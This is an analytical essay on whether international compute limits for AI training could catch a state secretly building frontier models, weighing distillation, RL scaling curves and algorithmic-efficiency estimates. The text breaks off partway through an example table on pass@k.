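An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so 512 of them at 40% utilisation reach MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP in six days. That cluster is 32 times the size of the largest one the draft allows to go undeclared. But it is only 3% of the 17,000 Chinese chips that the audit standard in *Introducing Plan A* could miss.

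Meanwhile, open models keep improving. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares DeepSeek's new base models with V3.2's, before any post-training. The smaller one, V4-Flash, scores higher than V3.2 on most of the tests, though it uses 13 billion weights for each token and V3.2 uses 37 billion. The larger one, V4-Pro, scores 55.2% on a test of factual recall, compared with 28.3% for V3.2. A state that switched from V3.2 to V4-Flash would start with a better model and need about a third as much compute per rollout token. DeepSeek also included records of AI agents at work in the later part of pretraining, so the base models have already been trained on the kind of task that RL would use.

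A treaty could stop this, though. Pretraining took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP for V4-Flash and 10^25 for V4-Pro, going by DeepSeek's token counts. MIRI's draft treaty bans training above 10^24 FLOP, so nobody could lawfully build a successor, and a cheat would still be starting from the models that existed when the treaty took effect. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, like those proposed by Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues, developers could keep releasing better base models for years.

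### Specialists merged into one model

The leading recipe changed again in 2026. Developers had found that RL on one skill tends to damage others, so they began to train several specialist models and combine them. Xiaomi introduced the method with MiMo-V2-Flash, an open model that uses 15 billion of its 309 billion weights for each token. Lambert lists DeepSeek V4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models among the later models that use it.

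Xiaomi first fine-tuned its base model on millions of examples, then made copies and trained each with RL in one field, such as coding, web search or mathematics. Finally, a single student practised in every field, with the specialist for that field scoring each token, as in on-policy distillation. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) notes that the teachers are usually no bigger than the student. They are copies of the same base model, and their advantage comes only from specialised training. DeepSeek used more than ten teachers for V4. It compared the teacher's and student's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, not only the one the student wrote, because that made training more stable.

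The table gives Xiaomi's percentages before and after the merge, next to the best of the three closed models it compared (Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5).

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 95.0 |
| HMMT February 2025 (harder mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 | 97.5 |
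| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 | 77.2 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 | 54.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 21.2 | 21.2 | 22.1 | 37.5 |

The merge takes little compute compared with the rest of the recipe. Xiaomi says it can match the teachers' best performance with less than a fiftieth of the compute of an ordinary pipeline of fine-tuning and RL. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) measured merges on much smaller models, with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. The most compute-intensive took 383 and 416 GPU-hours, or about a day on 16 chips. That was 15 and 23 times as much as plain fine-tuning on text the teachers had written, not counting the compute used to generate that text.

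The specialists take more compute, because each needs its own RL. Xiaomi's coding teacher trained on about 120,000 practice environments. If the model made eight attempts in each, and every attempt filled its context of 262,144 tokens, the RL took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. This is a high guess, since most attempts would have been shorter, but it leaves out failed experiments and the CPUs that ran more than 10,000 environments at a time. It also leaves out the earlier Xiaomi specialists that wrote the fine-tuning examples. Without those examples, the coding teacher would not have started RL at 67.8%.

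A state that wants only one skill can train one specialist model and skip the merge. If it wants several, it can train the specialists separately, even in different buildings.

### Copying closed models

Distillation helps a cheating state most when the teacher is a model the state could not otherwise obtain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to models that have already been through expensive RL, and a customer can save the answers and fine-tune on them. Developers of closed models usually return text and withhold most of the token probabilities, so the customer cannot do full on-policy distillation. But Hugging Face points out that plain fine-tuning works with text alone. DeepSeek trained its small models on R1's reasoning this way.

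Some companies appear to have done this on a large scale. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot did. They also mention that the testing company Andon Labs found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but they give this little weight because GLM-5 could have learned to do so from AI-written text on the web.

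Fine-tuning on this much text takes little compute. If the 13 million exchanges averaged 5,000 tokens, training a model with 32 billion active weights on all of them once would take about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. That is an eighth of MIRI's limit, and 16 H100s could do it in 23 days.

If a leader triples its spending on RL, its model becomes a better teacher, but a follower need not use more compute to copy it. The compute needed for copying depends on the size of the student model and the number of tokens it learns from. It will rise somewhat if the new abilities show up only in long tasks, but even 100,000 examples of a million tokens each would take only about 2 × 10^22 FLOP with the same student.

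Company budgets offer weaker support. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in the year to September 2025, compared with about $5 billion for OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu reason that a company that learns from others should need fewer experiments and put a larger share of its compute into final runs. MiniMax's share was about 23% and OpenAI's was 10%. But Z.ai's was only 12%, as was MiniMax's when they excluded its video models, so they call the evidence inconclusive.

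Copying also has limits. Thinking Machines Lab warns that a student model can pick up a teacher model's style and confidence without its accuracy. Developers of closed models often hide the full reasoning, which is the most useful part to learn from. Millions of requests also leave records with the seller, and Anthropic noticed this kind of violation, which inspectors who count chips would miss.

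### What the cheap recipes depend on

Someone who expects heavier RL to expose cheaters can accept all these numbers and still doubt that the recipes would help a state much. Most of the recipes reproduce abilities that another model already had. s1 learned from Gemini, the small Qwen models learned from R1, and Thinking Machines Lab's student learned from its own finished version. If the teacher is an open model that the treaty permits, a state gains nothing by copying it except perhaps a smaller model that is cheaper to run. To surpass the permitted models, the state needs a closed teacher or its own RL, and the cost of RL has been rising.

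The recipes also need a good base model. ReasonMaxxer raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B by 12 points, but that of Mistral-7B, an older model of the same size, by only 3. Conventional RL did not improve Mistral-7B. A state would choose the better base, so cheap gains are still possible. But the results suggest that much of the ability that cheap post-training seems to add was paid for earlier, when developers put reasoning and code into the pretraining data.

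The choice of tests also makes cheap recipes look better than they are. AIME has only 30 problems a year, and every answer is a whole number, which makes it ideal for automatic grading. R1 scored 41 points higher than the finished version of DeepSeek-V3 on AIME 2024 but only 7 points higher on SWE-bench Verified, which DeepSeek attributed to having very little RL data for software engineering. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash is within a point of Gemini 3 Pro on AIME 2025, but it is 15 points behind on Humanity's Last Exam and scores about half as much on a test of finding details in long documents. Xiaomi acknowledges "a clear gap" to the strongest closed models and plans to narrow it with a larger model and more compute.

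Further gains also require more data. Thinking Machines Lab estimated that plain fine-tuning would need 400,000 examples to reach 60% on AIME 2024 and about two million to reach 70%.

R1 holds up best against these objections. DeepSeek had no stronger teacher for R1-Zero's RL, used a base model that anyone could soon download, and matched o1 in both programming and mathematics, with compute at or below MIRI's limit. But R1's attempts were short: DeepSeek capped evaluation outputs at 32,768 tokens, and the reasoning examples it collected in mathematics, science and code averaged 5,000 to 7,000, while a software task in 2026 can take hundreds of thousands. R1's price is therefore good evidence of what it cost to reach the abilities of early 2025, but much weaker evidence of what it costs to reach today's.

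Xiaomi's coding specialist is the best evidence for longer tasks. It came within three points of the leading closed models on real software repairs, after RL that probably took less than 10^23 FLOP. Xiaomi had to build the base and the earlier specialists first, but it has since published MiMo-V2-Flash, and a state that started from that model could skip most of that work. INTELLECT-3 supports the same conclusion, since Prime Intellect got better performance from an open base than the company that made the base had.

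## The view that the share of compute is the wrong thing to watch

Most of the evidence that RL has become compute-intensive is given as a percentage, either of the compute used for one model or of all the compute a company uses. Inspectors look for buildings, power supplies and chips, and how much of these a developer needs depends on the absolute amount of compute. On this view, a rising share is evidence about detection only when combined with total compute, and the total needed for a given ability keeps falling. Barnett (2026), who works at MIRI, comes close to this position in *The Closing Window*, warning that limits on training will fail once developers can train dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor.

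### Share times total

For a single model,

post-training compute = share × total training compute

Suppose a model takes 10^25 FLOP in all, and post-training's share rises from 5% to 50%. Post-training then grows tenfold, from 5 × 10^23 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP. On 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, it would take 146 days instead of 15. (A constant total means that pretraining has shrunk to make room. If the developer leaves pretraining alone and adds RL until the two are equal, post-training grows 19-fold.)

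Now suppose that better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a fixed ability threefold every year. A job that took C FLOP at the start takes C/3^t after t years. The tenfold increase is gone when 3^t = 10, so

t = log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

The 19-fold increase takes 2.7 years to undo. After that, a state can make the same model as before with the compute it originally needed, even though the share is still 50%.

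The share can also rise without any extra RL. A developer who uses 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and 10^24 for RL has an RL compute share of 9%. If a better recipe cuts pretraining to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, the share rises to 83%, even though the RL run and the chips it uses haven't changed.

### How fast the total falls

The threefold rate is an assumption, though a common one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates close to it: 2.8-fold a year from Epoch AI (the required compute halves every eight months), about fourfold from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and about threefold from a study of prices.

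Newer estimates are mostly higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute any model had used to reach each of several levels of ability, and measures how quickly that minimum fell. But Epoch AI warns that trends estimated this way often rest on a handful of models, and that the method has occasionally produced absurd results, such as 30,000-fold a year.

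Another estimate of algorithmic progress, for small runs, is much lower. An earlier study found that algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100-fold at small scales. Much of the rest came from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the run. According to Epoch AI, their results imply a gain of 2.23-fold a year for runs of 10^23 FLOP, which is MIRI's limit for post-training. That figure is an extrapolation, since the largest experiments used only 10^18 FLOP.

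| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to undo a tenfold increase | Time for a 10^26 FLOP job to shrink to 10^23 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.23-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, at 10^23 FLOP) | 2.9 years | 8.6 years |
| Threefold (older estimates) | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| Tenfold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 1 year | 3 years |
| 60-fold (MIRI's high estimate) | 7 months | 1.7 years |

None of these rates measures post-training alone. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* covered only pretraining, and Epoch AI says that later estimates still don't fully capture post-training, because developers publish too little about the compute they use for it. Single results, such as the tenfold saving that Alibaba's Qwen team got from on-policy distillation, show that post-training can come to need much less compute, but they don't give a yearly rate. Threefold therefore looks cautious for training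 as a whole and is close to a guess for RL.

Every rate in the table also refers to a fixed level of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes between needing less compute to reach a given level and getting more ability from a given amount of compute. A state that wants to reproduce a 2026 model benefits from needing less compute. A leading developer can use the same improvement to train a better model with as much compute as before, or more. The compute needed for last year's abilities can therefore fall while the largest training runs grow.

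### What Anthropic and Magic disclosed

The best recent evidence on total training compute comes from Anthropic. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some considerably less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that these included models that advanced the frontier, and that McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that McCandlish confirmed the figure includes RL.

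In early 2025, Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick, whom the programmer Simon Willison quotes, that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger. Nearly two years later, though, most of its models were still below 10^26 FLOP.

Meanwhile, Anthropic's company-wide compute bill had risen, by You's estimate, to nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023. At $2 an hour for an H100 and 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's bill. A company's compute bill can therefore rise sharply without any single run becoming very large.

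"Most" leaves room for exceptions, though. Replying to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that the strongest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 FLOP without contradicting the statement. Even 10^26 FLOP would occupy 10,000 H100s for 292 days, and if half of it were RL, that half would be 500 times MIRI's limit for post-training. The disclosure is strong evidence that not every advance at the frontier needs a much larger run, but weak evidence that a state could hide such an advance.

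In September 2026, Magic, a company that develops coding models, reported a much sharper fall. According to its paper *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), Magic matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, for roughly $500,000. Magic measured how well each model predicted text kept out of Magic's own training data. The score, in bits per byte, is the average amount of information needed to correct the model's predictions for each byte of text, so lower is better. On private program code, V4 Pro scored 0.202. Magic trained models of several sizes, drew a curve through their scores, and read off how much compute its own recipe needed to reach 0.202, which was 48 times less than DeepSeek had used. Since V4 Pro took about 10^25 FLOP, that comes to around 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or six days on 1,000 H100s.

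This is a company's account of its own work, and the reduction in compute varies widely with the text. Compared with V4 Pro, it was 127-fold for worked solutions to mathematics problems but 21-fold for mathematics papers. Compared with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, it was only 15-fold for the worked solutions. Magic also gave less weight to subjects such as local news, sport and facts about well-known people, so part of the gain comes from specialising. Magic attributes the result to tens of changes to the model's design, training method and data, so a state would have trouble copying it. Predicting text well is also only the starting point for RL, and Magic's post does not show that its model would be as good as V4 Pro after post-training.

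If other developers can repeat even part of this, pretraining itself may no longer be a visible benchmark for the size of RL. The first view assumes that RL on the scale of pretraining must be large because pretraining is large. But if pretraining takes six days on 1,000 chips, an equal amount of RL takes only another six days on the same chips. The state might not even need a permitted base model, since it could pretrain its own. A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, like the one in MIRI's draft, would also do less to stop better base models from appearing. When Magic scaled its run up tenfold, to roughly 10^24 FLOP, the resulting model beat every open base model that Magic tested.

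### Problems with rules that count compute

Critics of compute thresholds made a related argument before these disclosures. In 2025, Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter objected that adding up FLOP treats very different kinds of training as equal. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, after extra training that probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Spending the same compute on more pretraining would hardly have changed the score. MIRI's draft partly addresses this objection by setting a lower limit for post-training than for training as a whole.

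Epoch AI also noted that when a small model learns from a large one, regulators typically count only the small model's training compute. They may ignore the compute that went into the large model, into training the models that grade RL attempts, or into writing synthetic data. For Microsoft's phi-4, writing synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. Software tools can also improve a finished model without further training. Epoch AI would still keep compute thresholds, partly because the most capable models will probably continue to come from the developers that spend the most on compute.

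Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that regulators liked pretraining because only a few companies could afford it and scaling laws let officials predict roughly how capable the next model would be. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Caputo expected a shortage of text to stop progress in pretraining. More companies would then reach the frontier by other routes, and regulators would find them harder to track.

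So far pretraining hasn't stalled. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reproduces figures from Anthropic for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The loss was 0.279 for three successive Sonnet models up to February 2025, then fell to 0.237 by Claude Fable 5.2 in late 2026. Caputo's warning about thresholds still holds, but for a different reason. Pretraining kept improving while most Claude models stayed under 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed lowering it to 10^25 for large developers.

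A relative test is also flawed, because it can treat identical RL runs differently. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's legal duties at a threshold of one third of the compute used to train the original. Suppose a company gives the same RL run of 10^24 FLOP to two base models that are equally good at predicting text, one trained with 10^25 FLOP and the other, using a recipe like Magic's, with 2 × 10^23. The run amounts to 10% of the first model's original compute and 500% of the second's, so the company counts as a provider only for the second. Yet each run takes 1,000 H100s about 29 days and uses ten times MIRI's absolute limit.

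The Commission's test may be reasonable for its purpose, because it roughly reflects how much of the finished model is the modifier's work. But it would be useless for finding a hidden cluster, because a state could stay under the threshold by choosing a base model whose original developer had wasted compute.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers agree limits based partly on pretraining loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who thinks this would work much better than limits on compute alone, because so much of the recent acceleration comes from efficiency. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that loss does not depend on RL. By Anthropic's figures, a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model. Measuring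 loss also requires access to the model, which inspectors looking for a secret programme would not have.

### Whether a moving frontier keeps the total high

Defenders of compute monitoring can reply that developers under inspection benefit from efficiency gains too, so a cheat that catches up with last year's model is still behind. A state that wants to match the newest models must keep up with the leader's total compute, which may be rising. In an earlier forecast, *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, Nesov predicted that the largest runs would grow from about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026 to 2 × 10^28 in 2028. Nesov has since lowered some related estimates, but still expects Anthropic's next large model to take around 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

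According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, though it would still need a lot of compute for experiments, synthetic data and RL. If so, a leading developer is visible largely because of the research around its final run, and a cheat can skip some of that research.

Small runs may also gain less from new methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a design change saves 10% at 10^20 FLOP but makes a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. If real improvements follow this pattern, a state with a small cluster will gain less from the same research paper than a monitored developer will. This is the most useful part of the reply for inspectors, because it applies even if everyone knows the same methods. But the evidence comes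 from pretraining, and a state that starts from an open model already benefits from someone else's large run.

How much the rest of the reply helps depends on the treaty. Under MIRI's draft, the legal frontier would stop advancing, so a cheat would only have to pass a fixed level of capability, and every gain in efficiency would make that easier. For this reason, Barnett wants a treaty to also restrict research into more efficient training. Barnett thinks limits on compute would probably become unworkable if progress continued until one consumer chip could train a dangerous model.

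Plan A, the proposed deal between the United States and China, would let development continue but require developers to publish their algorithmic advances, so a secret programme would get them too. backslashN argues that publication was meant to be safe because only monitored clusters would be large enough to use the methods, and that Anthropic's figures put this in doubt. Nesov replies that whether publication is safe depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities take. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that the improvements of 2026 would bring an equivalent model down to about 10^26. If the nearly 17,000 Chinese chips that Plan A's audits could miss were as fast as H100s, they would need almost six months to produce such a model.

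## How much ability each increase in reinforcement learning compute buys

A state that cannot match a leader's RL run can still do part of it. Suppose a leader spends 10^25 FLOP on RL and gains 40 points on some test. MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP is 1% of that compute. If the first 1% brings 30 of the 40 points, a state can get most of the benefit from a small cluster and has a strong reason to cheat. If it brings only 2 points, a small violation is hardly worth the risk, and a state that wants more needs a cluster large enough for inspectors to find. People who expect heavier RL to expose cheaters assume that the gains come late in the run, while people who point to low-compute recipes assume that they come early.

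### The same base model with more RL

The cleanest test would keep one base model and vary only the RL. OpenAI came close with o1 and o3, which it built on the same base model, GPT-4o. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures showing how much the two models gained.

One of these figures is pretraining loss, the average of −log p over text that the base model did not see in training, where p is the probability the model gave to each actual next token. With natural logarithms, a model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.4 has a loss of 0.92, and at a probability of 0.5 the loss is 0.69. OpenAI measures loss on code from its own codebase, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis from the evaluator METR. Anthropic uses different data and units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves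 but not their heights, as *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains.

The other figure is a score on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the method behind the index. A statistical model gives every AI model an ability and every benchmark a difficulty on one scale, choosing the values that best fit the test results, so models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and adds many internal benchmarks. An unofficial summary titled *Epoch AI* includes a warning against comparing Anthropic's scores directly with the public ones, though the two are within a few points of each other for OpenAI's older models.

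Kaplan published both figures for a range of models, and 机器之心 reproduces them:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to RL. Epoch AI finds that the best models without long reasoning improved by 6 points a year on the public index, so a 22-point gain would have taken them more than three and a half years. GPT-4.5, which had a better base model but no comparable RL, gained only 10 points.

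With about a tenth of o3's RL compute, o1 achieved 15.5 of the 22 points, or 70%. o3 gained the other 6.5 points, but the extra compute alone may have brought less than that, because o3 came out four months later and presumably had better training tasks and methods as well. This suggests that a developer cheating with a small cluster could get most of the gain, although 6.5 points is about a year of progress at the older rate.

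The base model also soon improved. Cotra and Denain find that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Mowshowitz dates the faster improvement to GPT-5.3. Ord suspects that the sudden change is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. If the change is real, a state with an older base model may be at a growing disadvantage, depending on how much a better base model improves the results of RL.

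### A joint law for pretraining and RL

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much ability each increase in reinforcement learning (RL) compute adds. Only the largest companies can afford to pretrain dozens of language models and put each through RL, so they used chess, where small models can play reasonably well and a program can check every move.

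They trained chess models in the same stages as language models. In pretraining, the models learned to predict the next move in millions of human games from the website Lichess. They were then fine-tuned on examples in which the model writes out several possible continuations before choosing one. In RL, the models attempted chess puzzles and earned a reward of 1 if every move was right and 0 otherwise. The pretrained models had between 5 million and 1 billion weights. For the main comparison, the researchers ran RL on models of four sizes, starting from various points in pretraining, for a total of 36 combinations.

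This formula fitted the results:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

- R is the share of puzzles that the model solves at the first attempt after RL.
- L is the model's pretraining loss, and f is a function that turns it into a puzzle score. A lower loss gives a higher score.
- N is the number of weights in the model and T is the number of tokens in its pretraining.
- g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, which depends on N and T.
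- C is the RL compute in FLOP.
- C_ref is a fixed reference amount of RL compute, which the researchers set at 10^20 FLOP.

As an invented example, suppose a model has f(L) = 60% and g = 8 points. With 10^20 FLOP of RL it solves 60% of the puzzles, because the second term is zero. With 10^19 it solves 52%, and with 10^18 it solves 44%. Each further gain of 8 points takes ten times as much compute as the last.

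Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL compute. The ranking by loss matched the ranking by final score almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99 at the highest RL compute. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster during RL, with a correlation of 0.84 between the rate of improvement and the logarithm of the token count. The number of weights had a smaller effect on this rate.

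Shen and colleagues then worked out how best to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. When the budget was small, extra pretraining helped more than extra RL, because RL achieved little when it started from a weak model. As the budget grew, the best share for RL rose, from 5% to 32% for the model with 20 million weights. The fitted formula gives a share of about 20% for a model with 50 million weights and 28% for one with 680 million, each at the budget where that size first becomes the best choice.

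The researchers also pretrained a language model with 1 billion weights, mostly on mathematical text. They saved 14 versions at points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens and ran the same RL on them. As with chess, the versions with more pretraining scored higher after RL and improved faster during it.

Both sides can use these results. A state that starts from a strong open model gets both the high starting score and the steep slope for free. The best way to divide a budget doesn't concern such a state, since it can put all its compute into post-training. On the other hand, the rising RL share suggests that leading developers had good reason to spend so heavily on RL and will continue to do so. The formula also shows what happens to the gap between them. If a leader and a cheat have the same base model, the term f(L) cancels and the leader's advantage is

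g × log₁₀(leader's RL compute ÷ cheat's RL compute)

A better base model raises g, so it improves the cheat's model in absolute terms but leaves it further behind the model of a leader who spends 100 times as much.

This formula can't be relied on to give numbers for frontier models, though. RL in the chess experiments used between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP, so MIRI's limit is a thousand times more than the largest run, and Cursor's estimated training for Composer 2.5 is over 300,000 times more. The straight line also only approximates the middle of a longer curve. It rises without limit, but a puzzle score can't exceed 100%, and Shen and colleagues found that slopes already shrank on easy puzzles that strong models had nearly mastered. The finding that better base models learn faster from RL is more likely to carry over than any particular slope, because it held in two very different domains.

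### Curves that level off

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted the whole curve, including the part where it flattens:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the score before RL, and A is the ceiling it approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the gain from R₀ to A, and B controls how steep the curve is. The curve is S-shaped when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

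For example, let R₀ be 20%, A 60%, C_mid 10^22 FLOP and B 1. The score is then 24% at 10^21 FLOP, 40% at 10^22, 56% at 10^23 and 59.6% at 10^24. The last tenfold increase adds nine times as much compute as had been used before it, but raises the score by less than 4 points. A leader who trains to 10^24 FLOP therefore scores only slightly higher than a cheat who stops at 10^23.

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on these experiments, most of them on a model with 8 billion weights solving math problems. For the largest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted the next 50,000. Their Nvidia GB200 chips are about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. If RL uses 5% to 20% of a chip's theoretical speed, as Denain and Wu assume, the whole run took between 4.5 × 10^22 and 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The S-curve has therefore held up to about MIRI's limit,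 although on a model far smaller than a state would choose.

The ceiling depended on how the researchers trained the model. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, which takes very little extra compute, raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some methods that did better on small budgets had lower ceilings and lost their lead on large ones. Other common adjustments helped the model approach the ceiling faster but did not raise it. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, a larger model in the same study beat the smaller model's final result with a sixth of the RL compute. A cheat can therefore make up for some missing compute by using published methods and a bigger open model.

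It is hard to tell from the early part of a curve whether a real RL run is near a ceiling. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both the straight line and the S-curve to two RL runs on a Qwen base model with 14 billion weights. Over the first 200 steps, the two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. They then continued the runs to step 350, almost doubling the compute. The run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that also included programming problems levelled off in line with the S-curve. Forecasts for coding and planning tests were less reliable than those for mathematics.

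So doubling the compute was enough to tell the two formulas apart, though a different one fit better in each run. Treaty drafters have much less evidence about what 100 times more RL would do. Cheng and colleagues also cite Meta's April 2026 report on its model Muse Spark, in which scores kept rising in a straight line as RL continued. But those scores came from training, and gains on training tasks don't always carry over to other work.

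### Ord's comparison with longer reasoning

A developer can also improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer, which takes more compute every time someone uses the model. Ord compared the two methods in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* and concluded that a developer needs about 10,000 times more RL compute to match the gain from 100 times more reasoning.

Ord started with two charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing scores on the school mathematics test AIME over a 100-fold increase in compute. With longer reasoning, the score rises from about 20% to 80%. With more RL, it rises from about 33% to 66%. The RL slope is roughly half as steep, so a gain that takes two tenfold increases in reasoning compute takes about four in RL compute. OpenAI's later chart for o3 fits this estimate, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.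 Comparisons between finished models also fit. With ten times as much RL as o1, o3 did about as well while using a third of the tokens.

Early on, this poor rate hardly mattered because RL used so little compute. If RL for o1 used 1% as much compute as pretraining and RL for o3 used 10%, the tenfold increase raised total training compute by only about a tenth. Once a developer uses as much compute for RL as for pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimated that another jump the size of GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more RL compute, which no developer could provide. He expected RL scaling to become impractical after one or two more increases of 10 to 100 times.

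If Ord's numbers are right, and 100 times more RL compute improves a model as much as 10 times more reasoning, a cheating state with 1% of the leader's RL compute can make up the difference by letting its model reason ten times as long. A company with hundreds of millions of users could hardly afford that, but a state that wants a few thousand good answers could. Inspectors who look for large training runs would not necessarily notice the extra reasoning.

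Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that the evidence for Ord's estimate is thin. The estimate depends on a few points read off one company's charts for one kind of test, and OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part of the total cost. Better methods may have changed the slope since. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, models trained with their recipe improved more than twice as fast with compute as models trained with a standard one, though at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. If frontier RL has improved as much, 100 times more RL now helps a model about as much as letting it reason 100 times as long. The state with 1% of the leader's RL compute would then have to let its model reason 100 times as long to match the leader's, unless it used the better recipe too.

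Epoch AI also points out that RL lets a model complete tasks it could not do before with any amount of reasoning. For those tasks, a state cannot make up for missing RL by running the model longer. This is the more serious problem for a cheating state, because it probably applies most to the long, complicated tasks that developers now spend their RL budgets on. But Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by very roughly five to ten times a year. A state that needs ten times as much reasoning could therefore get it for the original price within about a year and a half.

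Newer models may benefit more from long reasoning than the ones Ord studied. Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that o1 and R1 benefited from extra reasoning only up to the length they were trained on, while some recent models keep improving well beyond it. Tillman thinks developers began to master this only in the past year, perhaps only in some fields, and that it probably works best where a model can recognise partial progress, as in mathematics or hacking. A state that obtained an open model with this ability could do more with a small RL budget. If the ability itself takes a lot of RL to teach, the state would have to wait for someone to publish such a model.

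### Existing abilities or new ones

How far a small RL budget can go also depends on whether RL teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on those it could already solve. To tell the two apart, researchers give a model many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

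The pass@k of a whole test is the average over its problems. Pass@1 measures how reliable the model is, and pass@k with a large k shows how many problems it can solve at all. In this invented example, a test has two problems:

| | Success per attempt on A | Success per attempt on B | pass@1 | pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | almost 100% |
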